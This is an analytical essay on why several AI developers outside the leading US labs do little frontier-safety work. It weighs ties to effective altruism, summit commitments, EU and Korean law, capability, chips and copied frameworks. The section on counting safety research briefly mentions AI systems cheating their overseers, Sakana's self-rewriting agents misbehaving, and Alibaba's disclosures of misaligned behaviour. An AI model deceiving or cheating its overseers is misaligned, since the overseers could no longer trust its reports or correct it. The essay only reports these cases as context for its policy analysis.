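SaferAI rates the text of companies' safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), all from SaferAI, assessed twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria for identifying, analysing, treating and governing risk. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, about three times the median score.

METR's December 2025 list also has twelve companies, including Naver, so Naver's 2024 framework was probably among those that Stelling and colleagues assessed. Mistral, Aleph Alpha, LG, Sakana and the five Chinese developers had no framework to rate. Companies are either on METR's list or not, so Naver, whose framework had no tests, counts the same as Anthropic and OpenAI, and Mistral counts the same as developers that never promised a framework.

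SaferAI also co-wrote G42's framework, so if that was one of the twelve, SaferAI was rating some of its own work. The written criteria reduce this problem because another team could apply them to the same texts and compare the results.

Stanford CRFM's transparency index measures how much a developer discloses about its data, its models and their use. Mistral's zero for explaining how it acquires data is not direct evidence about weapons or control, and a company could publish every detail of a dangerous model. The index is useful here mainly as a check, because a low score from a university team interested in disclosure makes it less likely that Mistral does badly only with people who worry about catastrophe.

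### The raters' own ties to effective altruism

Several of these raters belong to the field that effective altruists helped build. METR developed responsible scaling policies with Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's co-founder. Open Philanthropy has given grants to the Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety and the Berkeley centre run by Stuart Russell, one of the seven reviewers. SaferAI's founder came through French AI-safety training, and its funders are unidentified. Stanford's teams and the institutions behind TrustLLM have no known ties of this kind, though nobody seems to have checked all 45 TrustLLM institutions.

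For its index, the Future of Life Institute took its framework indicators from SaferAI, one of its four sets of benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety, and much of its record of research from AI Lab Watch, a project by Zach Stein-Perlman. Treating SaferAI's ratings and the index as independent would therefore count some judgements twice.

Using these scores to judge whether effective altruism explains safety work is circular. People close to the movement helped decide that good practice means thresholds, dangerous-capability tests and a promise to pause. Companies with staff from the same circles do well on scorecards based on those things, while a company with a different tradition may do badly even where its practice is sound. For example, LG's project reviews assign each remedy to a named person with a deadline, but this would add very little to its score on most of these scales. The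 six markers have the same bias because they come from the practice of the leading Western labs.

Outside testing is an especially hard marker to interpret because an EA tie, as defined at the start, can be through a contracted evaluator. Apollo Research tested models for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and SecureBio worked for OpenAI and Meta. If either group has EA funding, hiring it would give a company both credit for outside testing and an EA tie. The two would then be correlated by definition, so the correlation would not be evidence about causes.

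The bias probably doesn't explain Mistral's position. AIR-Bench, where Mistral did worst, comes from academic researchers who based its categories on government rules and company policies. The review panel isn't an EA panel either. It includes Zeng Yi, who runs a state-backed safety institute in Beijing, and Sneha Revanur, who founded the youth advocacy group Encode. The reviewers were also critical of Anthropic, which has some of the best-known links to EA. They gave it a D+ for existential safety, and one wrote that the company's retreat from its pause commitment had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

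### Counting safety research

Counting papers would be a simple way to compare the ten developers on the third marker, published frontier-safety research, but no known published count covers them all. The total that The Cognitive Revolution cites for China includes universities, which produce most of the work. AI Lab Watch tracks the leading Western labs, and the Future of Life Institute had to add papers by hand for companies that AI Lab Watch leaves out.

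The table gives a rough minimum count of each developer's safety papers. It includes a paper if at least one author works for the developer, the paper appeared in or after January 2025, and its main subject is misalignment, dangerous capabilities or human oversight of AI. The table covers only work that the companies themselves have publicised. It isn't based on a full search of paper databases, so a zero means that no qualifying paper is known.

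| Developer | Known papers that qualify | Closest other work |
|---|---|---|
| Naver | 0 | Earlier datasets on bias and sensitive questions |
| LG AI Research | 0 | A study of AI graders that fall for persuasive language |
| Mistral | 0 | Shieldstral, a content filter |
| Aleph Alpha | 0 | AtMan, published in 2023 |
| Sakana AI | 0 | The Darwin Gödel Machine, mainly about capability |
| Z.ai | 1 | The qualifying paper is its guide to releasing open models |
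| DeepSeek | 0 | Warnings about misuse in its R1 paper |
| Alibaba, Moonshot, MiniMax | Unknown | Alibaba's disclosures about misaligned behaviour |

The counting rule matters a lot with numbers this small. If papers that merely report an AI system cheating its overseers counted, Sakana would have at least one and would probably be the most interesting of the five non-Chinese developers. If guides without experiments didn't count, Z.ai would drop to zero. A database search would most likely raise the figure for Alibaba, which has a large research staff.

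Counting papers by employer also produces both overcounts and undercounts. For example, a university paper could be counted as a company one because a Tsinghua University student who worked on it has a part-time post at Z.ai. Sakana's best-known papers are collaborations with the University of British Columbia, and it isn't clear who contributed the parts about safety. A fair comparison would also divide by the number of researchers, because Sakana can't publish as much as Google DeepMind on any subject.

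These problems affect comparisons among the smaller developers much more than comparisons between them and the leaders. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored above the rest on existential safety only because of their longer research records and their support for outside researchers. The reviewers found little evidence of engagement or little credible strategy at Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai.

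## Summits, laws and state programmes as a cause of safety work

When sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, only three had a detailed framework for severe risks. Ten had one soon after the February 2025 deadline. Government requests seem to have produced some safety documents, though Mistral and all the Chinese signatories missed the deadline. Laws have done less for frontier safety so far. South Korea's new law, for example, has a compute threshold well above what any Korean model is likely to have used.

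### What companies promised in Seoul

The text from the UK and Republic of Korea governments contains eight commitments. Signatories promised to assess severe risks before deployment, explain how they chose their risk thresholds, give examples of intolerable situations, and withhold any model whose risks they couldn't keep below those thresholds.

The commitments apply only to "frontier AI", meaning models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A developer that trails the leaders could argue that it has no such model and therefore nothing to assess. Mistral isn't known to have used this argument, and Naver, which also trailed the leaders, published a framework anyway.

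Signatories also promised to publicly explain any changes to their approach and give their reasons. Naver has given no known reason for dropping loss of control in 2026, so it appears to have fallen short of this promise.

Companies signed a second pledge in Seoul a day later. Asia Business Daily's *"Commitment to Responsible AI Development" ... Global AI Companies' 'Seoul Business Pledge'* lists LG AI Research, Naver, Kakao, SK Telecom, KT and Samsung among the companies that promised to develop and use AI responsibly. LG signed only this broader pledge, so it never promised to publish thresholds for severe risks.

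### Who published by the deadline

Frameworks were due by the Paris summit of 10–11 February 2025.

| Developer | Signed the Seoul commitments | Framework by the deadline | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naver | May 2024 | Yes | Not on the list |
| LG AI Research | No | No | Not on the list |
| Mistral | May 2024 | No | Signed |
| Aleph Alpha | No | No | Signed, but not for the safety chapter |
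| Sakana AI | No | No | Not on the list |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | May 2024 | No | Not on the list |
| MiniMax | After the summit | No | Not on the list |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot | No | No | Not on the list |

Naver published its framework 27 days after signing, almost eight months before the deadline. It had opened its Future AI Center that January and may well have started drafting before the summit. Unlike the deadline, the summit might explain this speed, since Naver's own government co-hosted it and Naver would have had good reason to arrive prepared.

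The Paris summit deadline mattered more elsewhere. Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published frameworks in February 2025, although xAI's was a draft. Six companies in three countries probably would not have finished such documents in the same month without the summit.

The deadline had less effect on the quality of the documents. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most of the sixteen companies, including Meta and xAI, had not met every part of the promise. Stelling and colleagues found many of the later commitments too vague for outsiders to predict what a company would do, or to tell afterwards whether it had kept them.

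Four more companies signed after the summit, bringing the total to twenty. By March 2025, METR counted twelve published frameworks. Nine of the eleven American signatories had published one, as had three of the nine based elsewhere (Naver, Canada's Cohere and G42). Of the other two American companies, IBM had only summarised its existing practices and Inflection AI had published nothing. Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR didn't count it as a framework for severe risks.

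*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* lists the Chinese signatories as Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. The British government updated the public list of signatories on 7 February 2025, and MLex (2025) reported a significant increase in the number of Chinese companies on it. The Paris summit began three days later, so the new signatories joined just as their frameworks were due.

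Companies seem more willing to sign what their own governments ask for. Naver and Samsung signed at a summit that South Korea co-hosted. Seventeen Chinese developers signed a domestic pledge in December 2024, and Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that its language is similar to that of the Seoul commitments. Six large Japanese companies filed reports under the Hiroshima Process, which began while Japan chaired the G7. But signing takes little effort, and Mistral did not keep its promise even though its own government hosted the summit at which the framework was due.

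### The EU Code's safety chapter

The EU has gone further than the summits by making some of this work a legal duty. Its AI Act sets special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the risks particular to the most advanced models. The Commission published its Code of Practice for general-purpose models in July 2025. According to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), only a small number of providers need the chapter on safety and security.

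Under that chapter, a company writes a framework that divides each severe risk into tiers and states which are acceptable. It describes the safeguards it would need at each tier and estimates when its models will exceed the highest tier they have reached so far. It runs quick tests at chosen points during development and a full assessment before launch. If the risk is unacceptable, the company adds safeguards and assesses the model again.

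Campos lists four risks that every such company has to manage: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Each company sends its framework and a report on each model to the Commission's AI Office. A company that did all this and published the results would have thick practice on at least three of the six markers. If it sent them only to the AI Office, outsiders might see no difference in its practice.

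Mistral signed the Code. Aleph Alpha is also on the Commission's list, but Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Germany's Aleph Alpha to join EU code of practice for AI models* that the company would accept only the chapters on transparency and copyright. That fits its move away from building frontier models. xAI signed only the safety chapter. The list includes no Japanese or Korean developer, and the Future of Life Institute found that DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba had taken no public position on the Code.

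The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. It can now demand documents, test models itself and order providers to restrict or withdraw them. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duties bind even companies that haven't signed the Code.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force on 22 January 2026. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie 2026) reports that officials presented it as the world's first law with safety duties for frontier AI. That claim is doubtful because the EU's duties had begun five months earlier.

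The threshold for "high-performance" AI is 10^26 operations of training compute, ten times the EU's. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), a law firm's guide, takes the figure from the notice for the decree that accompanies the Act. Eichen, in *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, gives the same figure from the final decree. (Some English summaries give it per second, which would be a measure of a computer's speed. The threshold is a running total.)

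Compute alone isn't enough to bring a model under the safety rules. Eichen explains that the model must also be state of the art and capable of widespread, significant effects on life, safety or basic rights. Its developer then has to:

- identify risks, using red-teaming among other methods
- update its risk assessments every quarter, through a group independent of the development, business and marketing teams
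- report a safety incident to the science ministry within 24 hours of learning about it

The penalties are small. Fines go up to 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the ministry has said it won't impose any in the first year. It can still order a company to correct a breach.

The threshold also leaves room for Korean developers to grow. When the government published a draft in September 2025, it said that no model in Korea or abroad had reached 10^26, though it expected some to soon. According to Asia Business Daily, officials took the number from an American national security memorandum.

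### Which models the laws reach

A common estimate of training compute is six times a model's active parameters times the number of tokens it trains on. A token is a word or part of a word. Active parameters are the ones the model uses for each token, often a small fraction of the total. The six is the sum of about two operations per active parameter to process a token and about four more to learn from it.

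Mistral Large 4 has 49 billion active parameters, so each token takes about 294 billion operations, and 10^25 operations are enough for 34 trillion tokens. The table repeats the calculation for two Korean developers. LG's newest K-EXAONE is more than three times the size of its predecessor, according to Asia Business Daily's *LG 'K-EXAONE' Passes Second Indigenous AI Foundation Model Assessment*. The K-EXAONE row assumes that the model's active parameters also tripled, which may not be true.

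| Model | Active parameters | Tokens to reach the EU's 10^25 | Tokens to reach Korea's 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | 49 billion | 34 trillion | 340 trillion |
| LG's first K-EXAONE | 23 billion | 72 trillion | 725 trillion |
| LG's K-EXAONE 2.0 | 69 billion (assumed) | 24 trillion | 242 trillion |
| Motif 3, from Korea's Motif Technologies | 13.2 billion | 126 trillion | 1,263 trillion |

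Mistral hasn't said how many tokens it used. Alibaba reported about 36 trillion for its Qwen3 models in 2025, so Large 4 could easily be on either side of the EU threshold. The formula also leaves out most of the compute used in reinforcement learning, because the model generates large amounts of text during that stage. Mistral was still running reinforcement learning when it opened the preview, so the model may have passed the threshold with fewer than 34 trillion tokens of ordinary training.

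No official classification of Large 4 is known. Even if it passed 10^25, the law would only presume that it carries systemic risk, and Mistral could contest this by arguing that the model isn't among the most advanced. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed it would cover only 5 to 15 providers. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 within a few years. They urged the Commission to update the threshold or make it easier for providers to contest the presumption.

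It is much clearer that LG's K-EXAONE models fall below the Korean threshold. The first would have needed about twenty times as much training text as Qwen3 to reach it, and the larger version would have needed nearly seven times as much. The frontier duty applies to whoever trained the model, including foreign companies with Korean users, so it is likely to apply to American developers long before it applies to LG.

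### What Mistral and Naver did after the laws began

The timing of Mistral's safety work fits the EU's legal dates fairly well. Mistral released Large 3 in December 2025, four months after the EU duties began, without publishing any dangerous-capability results. It arranged outside testing of Large 4 in October 2026, two months after the Commission gained its enforcement powers.

But Mistral's choice of tests is weaker evidence of the law's influence. The Code covers four risks, and Mistral's published results for Large 4 are mostly about one of them, cyberattacks. It may have assessed the others in a confidential report to the AI Office. Z.ai also delayed a model with strong hacking abilities that August, without having taken any position on the Code. So a company can decide to test such a model without signing up to Europe's rules, and Mistral might have run the same tests anyway.

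The evidence of a legal effect is better for the American companies. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Meta had refused to sign the voluntary EU Code, so the prospect of binding rules may influence even a company that rejects voluntary commitments. The institute also found that some of the frameworks lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear decision-maker.

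Korean law influenced Naver's second framework, which came less than six months after the AI Basic Act took effect and borrows the Act's definition of "high-impact" AI. That definition covers sensitive uses such as healthcare, hiring and loans. The rules on high-impact AI are the ones most likely to affect Naver, because it runs search and shopping services. The frontier rules, which require quarterly risk assessments, almost certainly don't apply to its models.

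The new law gave Naver a reason to put its effort into something else, though it didn't require the company to drop the quarterly reviews it had planned in 2024. If legal duties determine what companies do, a law that focuses on services can leave a company with less written policy on severe risk than before.

### Safety in the state foundation-model project

The Korean government can also influence developers through the chips it supplies to companies in its national foundation-model project. Naver lost that support in January 2026. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026) reports that LG, SK Telecom and Upstage advanced to the second round. Motif joined them in February.

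The government announced the second-round results in August. Asia Business Daily's *Government* (2026) gives the scoring system:

| Part of the evaluation | Points |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis's general index of model ability | 25 |
| Benchmark from Korea's National Information Society Agency | 15 |
| Expert evaluation | 35 |
| User evaluation | 25 |

Safety appears explicitly only in the agency's benchmark, which also measures general performance and reliability in a Korean setting. Safety must therefore have been worth less than 15 points, unless the experts also considered it. The newspaper's summary of their comments mentions domestic chips, popular services, mathematics and international partnerships, but not safety.

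A few points could still have mattered, because only 4 points separated the best and worst of the four teams on the benchmarks, and Motif was narrowly eliminated despite having the highest score on the general index. A team close to elimination therefore had some reason to improve its safety score. LG's large gain in safe answers came with K-EXAONE, its model for the project, so the competition may have encouraged that work. But the competition would have rewarded suitable answers in Korean, and its published criteria don't mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

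The government plans to raise its support for the three remaining teams from 768 of Nvidia's B200 chips to about 1,000. It could have made a dangerous-capability test a condition of receiving the chips, and that condition would have applied to LG without any change to the compute threshold.

### Japan's voluntary approach

Japan has mostly relied on guidance. Its 2025 AI law promotes AI research and use, and sets no compute threshold or fines. The government can look into cases where AI has harmed people's rights and advise the companies involved. Japan has no equivalent of the EU's duty to assess a powerful model before launch, so Sakana won't have to do this under Japanese law for its planned Sawara model.

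Japan's AI Safety Institute, which the government set up in February 2024, publishes guides that companies can use to evaluate and red-team their systems. These guides can help companies that already want to test their models, but they give other companies little reason to do so. The institute isn't known to have tested any of Sakana's systems before release.

Japan's main contribution to public reporting is the Hiroshima Process. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have filed substantial reports, according to the Future of Life Institute. Mistral hasn't, although France belongs to the G7. This voluntary process has brought in large, established Japanese companies such as NTT and Fujitsu. Sakana, the Japanese developer with the most unusual safety problems, apparently hasn't taken part, since it isn't among the six known Japanese participants.

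### Effective altruists and the wording of the rules

People close to effective altruism helped design what governments asked for, which is one objection to treating government action as a rival to the EA explanation. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, the Seoul commitments drew on the existing frameworks at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Holden Karnofsky and METR had developed the idea behind those frameworks a year earlier. So when Naver kept its promise to the Korean government, it also adopted a practice that effective altruists had helped invent.

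METR's influence continued after Seoul. It helped draft the EU Code and has since written a sample *Safety and Security Framework* to go with it, with French and Chinese versions that companies in Paris or Beijing could start from.

The list of supporters is weaker evidence. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) quotes praise for the Seoul commitments from METR's founder, Beth Barnes, and from Dan Hendrycks, who was then advising xAI. It also quotes executives from Microsoft and Amazon and a dean at Tsinghua University. People can praise an agreement without having helped write it, so these statements don't show who influenced the text.

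The objection explains well why the frameworks resemble one another and why they address severe risks at all, but it can't explain why some signatories complied and others didn't. Naver, Mistral and Zhipu all signed the same text on the same day, but only Naver published a framework by the deadline. None of the three has a known tie to effective altruism, so something else must explain the difference, such as their relations with their governments, business plans or leaders' views.

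It is harder to say what governments would have asked for without these experts. The G7's Hiroshima code of 2023 already covered weapons and self-replicating models, but people from the same field may have advised on that too. The Korean model competition is better evidence, because its published criteria reward ability, usefulness and fluency in Korean but don't include severe risk. It is only one programme, but it suggests that a government pursuing its own industrial goals may not ask developers about severe risks unless somebody presses it to.

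## Capability, money and borrowed ideas as rival explanations

Mistral and LG may do little frontier-safety work partly because their models are weaker than the leading American ones, LG's by a wide margin. But capability doesn't explain the differences between individual companies well. DeepSeek has less safety practice to show than Mistral, though their models are about equally strong, and Z.ai does more than Moonshot with a model of nearly the same strength.

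### How far behind they are

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis combines nine tests of knowledge, science, coding and office work into its Intelligence Index. It changed the tests several times in 2026, so only scores from the same version are comparable. A dash means no score was found.

| Model | Version 4.1.1 (August) | Version 4.3.2 (October) | Version 5 (November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 63 | – | – |
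| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | – | 58 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | – | 53 | – |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | – | 45 | – |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 60 | 44 | – |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | – | 39 | – |
| Mistral Large 4 | – | 38 (preview) | 26 |
| K-EXAONE 2.0 (LG) | 31 | – | 8 |

Scores in different columns should not be compared. The score of Moonshot's Kimi K3 fell from 60 to 44 between August and October because the tests became harder, not because the model got worse. Raschka (2026), who keeps a gallery of model designs, warns that a difference between scores from different test versions may reflect the tests as well as the models. Artificial Analysis' *Mistral* lists Mistral's score of 26 under version 5, and Raschka's snapshot confirms this.

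The 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 dates from late September, so it may come from a slightly earlier update of version 4.3. LG's 8 is rounded from 7.6, a score given in *K-EXAONE 2.0*, a page by Opper, which sells access to models. Opper doesn't name the version, but the tests it lists match version 5.

LG's August score was about half the leader's, and Mistral's in October was about two-thirds. Kim (2026), in *AAII*, reports that two Korean start-ups did much better than LG, with Motif scoring 47 and Upstage 42. According to an Edaily article, Motif's score comes from version 4.1.1, so LG's 31 is comparable with the 60 in Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 vs K-EXAONE* and the 63 that Artificial Analysis (2026) gives for Claude Opus 5.

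LG is further behind on the newer tests. Under Artificial Analysis' weights, roughly 5 of LG's 7.6 points on the index come from a test that rewards a model for knowing facts and not inventing them. K-EXAONE 2.0 scored 0% on both tests that require using a computer's command line. A model that can't do such tasks is unlikely to copy itself to another machine or run a cyberattack unaided. But the index is mostly in English, so it may underrate a model that LG built partly for Korean.

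It is harder to say how far the Chinese companies are from the frontier. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* concludes that the gap between the top American and Chinese models has almost closed. Kimi K3 was 3 points behind the leader in August, but the best Chinese model in October was 12 points behind, partly because of new American models and partly because of harder tests. A capability explanation's predictions about Chinese companies therefore depend on the month and the index.

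Artificial Analysis has also introduced a Progress Index, which it describes as one scale that stays consistent over time. Its statistical method estimates the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the models together, so models released years apart can be compared. The twelve highest scores in *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models* all belong to Chinese models, from 341 for a newer Kimi to 318 for a MiniMax model. Comparable scores for Mistral and LG would settle the problem with versions, but I found none.

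### Whether safety work follows capability

On the ten-developer scorecard, Z.ai has four partial scores, Mistral and LG have two each, and DeepSeek and Moonshot have none. Their capability doesn't follow that order. DeepSeek and Z.ai are almost level on the Progress Index, at 324 and 323, and Moonshot has the highest index score of the five. However, so little is known about Moonshot's safety practice that its lack of partial scores may be misleading.

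Sakana has three partial scores even though it has not trained a large model of its own. Its work on agents that rewrite themselves made misbehaviour easy to notice, which suggests that what a company builds can matter more than how strong its model is. LG's safety work, by contrast, is mostly about wrong or unsuitable answers. LG AI Research says that a Korean ministry has chosen its EXAONE 4.5 model to analyse more than 39,000 public safety reports a day, and that the drug regulator uses it in reviewing medicines. For those customers, the urgent risk is a wrong answer.

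Capability doesn't explain the difference between LG and Naver either. In December 2025 Naver's model scored 44 and LG's 43 on an older version of the index, according to Asia Business Daily's *Naver Cloud Inference AI Model Listed on Global Benchmark*. Naver had published a framework covering severe risks eighteen months earlier, while LG had made no such commitment. Motif and Upstage would be a better test within Korea because they have pulled ahead of LG, but what they do about severe risks is unknown.

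Following one company over time is more informative because its country and founders stay the same. The capability explanation fits this evidence better. Mistral and Z.ai both became more careful in 2026, when each had a model unusually good at hacking. Mistral's model, Large 4, was also a large step up in general ability, scoring 26 on version 5 of the index, compared with 5 for April's Medium 3.5.

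Naver's practice changed the other way. Its models have presumably improved since 2024, yet its new framework covers less about severe risk. The capability explanation could still hold if capability means distance from the leading developers instead of absolute ability, since Naver may have fallen further behind even as its models improved. The two measures are easy to confuse, but they lead to different predictions.

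Absolute capability is the weaker of the two explanations. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb finds the earliest closed model that matched each leading open model on the Intelligence Index. DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024, matched Claude 3 Opus, which came out about ten months earlier. Anthropic already had a responsible scaling policy when it released Claude 3 Opus, but DeepSeek has had models of that strength for two years without publishing a framework.

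Distance from the leaders is a better explanation, but the excuse that equally strong models have long been public is becoming less convincing. By June 2026, yaroslavvb put the best open models only two to three and a half months behind. That is hardly enough time for misuse to come to light, let alone for anyone to conclude that there wasn't any. LG can still make this argument, but DeepSeek and Z.ai can't make it convincingly.

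### Chips and money

Chips are the easiest resource to compare, because most of these companies lack figures for revenue and safety staff. Mistral AI trained Large 3 on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips, and Journal du Net's *Code, finance, français, cybersécurité... On a testé Mistral Large 4* reports that the company used 3,800 newer chips for Large 4. The Korean government was supplying each team in its model competition with 768 chips, about a fifth of the number used for Large 4, though LG may also have had its own.

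Kim reports that Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told the cabinet that the country had so few chips at the start that it made companies compete for them, and that this can't continue. He compared Korean models of 300 to 750 billion parameters with American ones of several trillion. A team competing for scarce chips will be reluctant to use them for safety tests that bring no points in the competition.

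Even so, a shortage of money is a poor explanation for the emptiest parts of the scorecard. If Mistral's chips cost $3 an hour each to rent, running 3,800 of them would cost $11,400 an hour. If the eleven experts who probed Claude Opus 4.7 for Anthropic were paid $10,000 each, they would cost about as much as ten hours of Mistral's cluster. The real bill would be higher, because this leaves out the engineers who would prepare the tests and the cost of a delayed launch, but it would still be small for a company that has just raised €3 billion.

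A framework costs even less. Naver published its first one within a month of promising it. If money were the main obstacle, Naver and LG, which are backed by large businesses, would have written thresholds long before a start-up did. A shortage of money better explains the lack of research. Publishing steadily on deception or control takes several specialists working for years, and a developer with a few hundred chips would rather have those people improve its model.

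### Misuse of a weaker open model

A model that trails the leaders overall may still be unsafe to publish, because abilities don't all improve together. K-EXAONE 2.0 can do almost nothing at a command line, but it answers 83% of the questions in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science problems. Someone trying to make a poison may need scientific advice more than help running software. GPQA isn't a weapons test, so the score doesn't show that the model is dangerous, but it is a reason for LG to check, especially since LG released the weights under a licence that allows unrestricted commercial use.

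Mistral Large 4's performance is also uneven. It trails Z.ai's smaller GLM-5.3-Flash by 4 points on the general index, but Tom's Hardware reports that both score 50 on Artificial Analysis's cyber index. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 score only 33 and 29 on that index because they declined some of the tasks. Mistral's model is well behind those two in general ability, but it may be close to the best available to an attacker who wants help with a task the other two refuse.

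Mistral's conduct in October suggests that it didn't consider Large 4 too weak to pose a risk. Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique* describes the preview as a monitored service that automatically blocked malicious requests. If those controls were necessary during the preview, Mistral needed a reason to think they were unnecessary once it published the weights three weeks later.

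The obvious reason not to test Large 4 is that Xiaomi's model was already available, which is a fair point if Large 4 is considered alone. But Z.ai and Xiaomi could cite each other's models in the same way, and eventually every company would have an excuse not to test. The argument also depends on how much a model adds to those already available, which its developer can't know without measuring it.

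Capability could still explain what companies do. A developer may skip the tests because it believes, rightly or wrongly, that a trailing model is harmless. The risk of misuse is an argument about what LG and Mistral ought to do. It counts against the capability explanation only if their managers accept the argument and still do nothing, because something other than a belief that their models are weak must then explain their inaction.

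### Too few cases, some of them copies

None of the five main developers has a known EA tie, so comparing them with one another can't measure the effect of ties. Comparing them with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind doesn't help much either, because those three have stronger models, more money and more EA ties, and any of these could explain differences in safety practice.

The most useful cases would be a company near the frontier without EA ties and a company far behind with them. Moonshot was near the frontier in August, but it is Chinese, so something about China could also explain a lack of safety work there. American developers with few EA ties, perhaps including Meta, allow a comparison within one country, and Artificial Analysis (2026) had Meta's best model within about 9 points of the leader in July. G42 might serve as the trailing company with a tie if its adviser SaferAI turned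 out to have EA funding.

There are also more possible causes than companies to compare. Mistral and LG differ in their countries, the laws they face, their customers, their chips and their chief executives' opinions, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. Adding Naver or Sakana brings in further differences, such as Naver's search business and Sakana's reliance on other companies' models.

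Copying also makes it harder to tell how many developers reached the same idea independently. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem, after Francis Galton, who objected in the 1880s that societies with similar customs may have borrowed them from one another. Shanghai AI Laboratory drew on Anthropic's policy, Z.ai's guide draws on the Shanghai laboratory, and Naver probably drew on Google DeepMind. Treating these as three separate discoveries that AI companies need danger thresholds would count one idea several times.

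In survey statistics, *n* cases with an average correlation of *r* carry about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent cases. With a correlation of 0.5, five companies would count as roughly 1.7 independent cases and ten as only 1.8, so adding more developers of the same kind barely helps. The 0.5 is a guess, and the true figure could be higher for frameworks, which companies copy openly, than for decisions about testing.

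Companies can also copy each other's inaction. DeepSeek and Alibaba can see that rivals release strong models without a safety framework and suffer no obvious penalty. Their own lack of frameworks is then partly a shared habit rather than a separate decision by each company.

Borrowed ideas therefore explain what the frameworks look like much better than they explain which developers write one. The ideas are freely available to anyone, and Mistral has publicly promised to use them. But it seems to lack a strong enough reason to write a framework, and access to the ideas doesn't provide that reason.

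### A worked update

Some arithmetic helps show how much the comparison with China can prove. A lack of EA ties, something specific to China, or distance from the frontier could each explain thin safety practice. Suppose each explanation starts with a probability of one in three, and the European, Japanese and Korean developers turn out to have safety practices as thin as those of the Chinese ones.

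If EA ties are the cause, that finding is likely, say 0.8, because both groups lack them. It is equally likely if distance is the cause, because both groups trail. If the cause is specific to China, developers elsewhere should do better, so the finding has a probability of only 0.2. Multiplying each starting probability by the matching figure gives 0.27 for EA ties, 0.27 for distance and 0.07 for a cause specific to China. These add up to about 0.6, and dividing each by that total gives the updated probabilities.

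| Explanation | Before | Chance of "as thin" | After "as thin" | After "thicker" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of EA ties | 0.33 | 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Something specific to China | 0.33 | 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.67 |
| Distance from the frontier | 0.33 | 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.17 |

The finding counts heavily against the China-specific explanation. If these companies had shown more extensive safety practice, the China-specific explanation would instead have risen to 0.67, because that result has a probability of 0.8 under it and 0.2 under each of the other two, ties and distance. Neither result can separate ties from distance, which remain equally probable because both predict the same thing about these companies.

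The result depends most on the figure of 0.2. Political controls could suppress the work in China while ordinary commercial pressure suppresses it in Paris and Seoul. If so, "as thin" would not be very surprising, and 0.5 would be a more reasonable figure. The China-specific explanation would then fall only to 0.24, with the other two at 0.38 each.

The finding itself is also uncertain, because 13 of the 30 entries for Chinese companies are unknown. If there is a 70% chance that the two groups are equally thin and a 30% chance that the non-Chinese group is thicker, averaging the last two columns of the table with those weights gives 0.36 for ties, 0.28 for China and 0.36 for distance. These are all close to the starting probability of one in three.

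Repeating the update for each company would be a mistake. Thin practice is four times as likely under the ties explanation as under the China-specific one. Treating the five companies as independent would raise that ratio to 1,024 to 1. If they amount to only 1.7 independent cases, the ratio is about 10 to 1, even before allowing for doubt about the scores.

A finding can separate the effects of ties to effective altruism and distance from the frontier only if the two explanations predict it differently. One example would be if Mistral caught up with the leaders, still had no ties, and began publishing thresholds and full test results. If the probability of this is 0.2 under the ties explanation, 0.4 under a cause specific to China and 0.7 under the distance explanation, then the probabilities in the "as thin" column change to 0.20 for ties, 0.10 for a China-specific cause and 0.70 for distance.

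Mistral's testing of Large 4 is weaker evidence of the same kind. With chances of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, distance would rise to 0.53 and ties would fall to 0.36. This partly double-counts the evidence, since the tests already inform the judgement that Mistral's safety practice is about as thin as that of Chinese companies. The tests also came two months after the EU began enforcing its rules, and none of the three explanations includes law.

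Leaving out an explanation makes the remaining ones look more probable. A fourth explanation is that companies do what their customers and governments ask of them. If it also gives "as thin" a probability of 0.8, and all four explanations start at one in four, the update puts ties, distance and outside demand at 0.31 each, and China at 0.08. The probability for EA ties falls from the earlier 0.44, although the evidence about the companies is the same.
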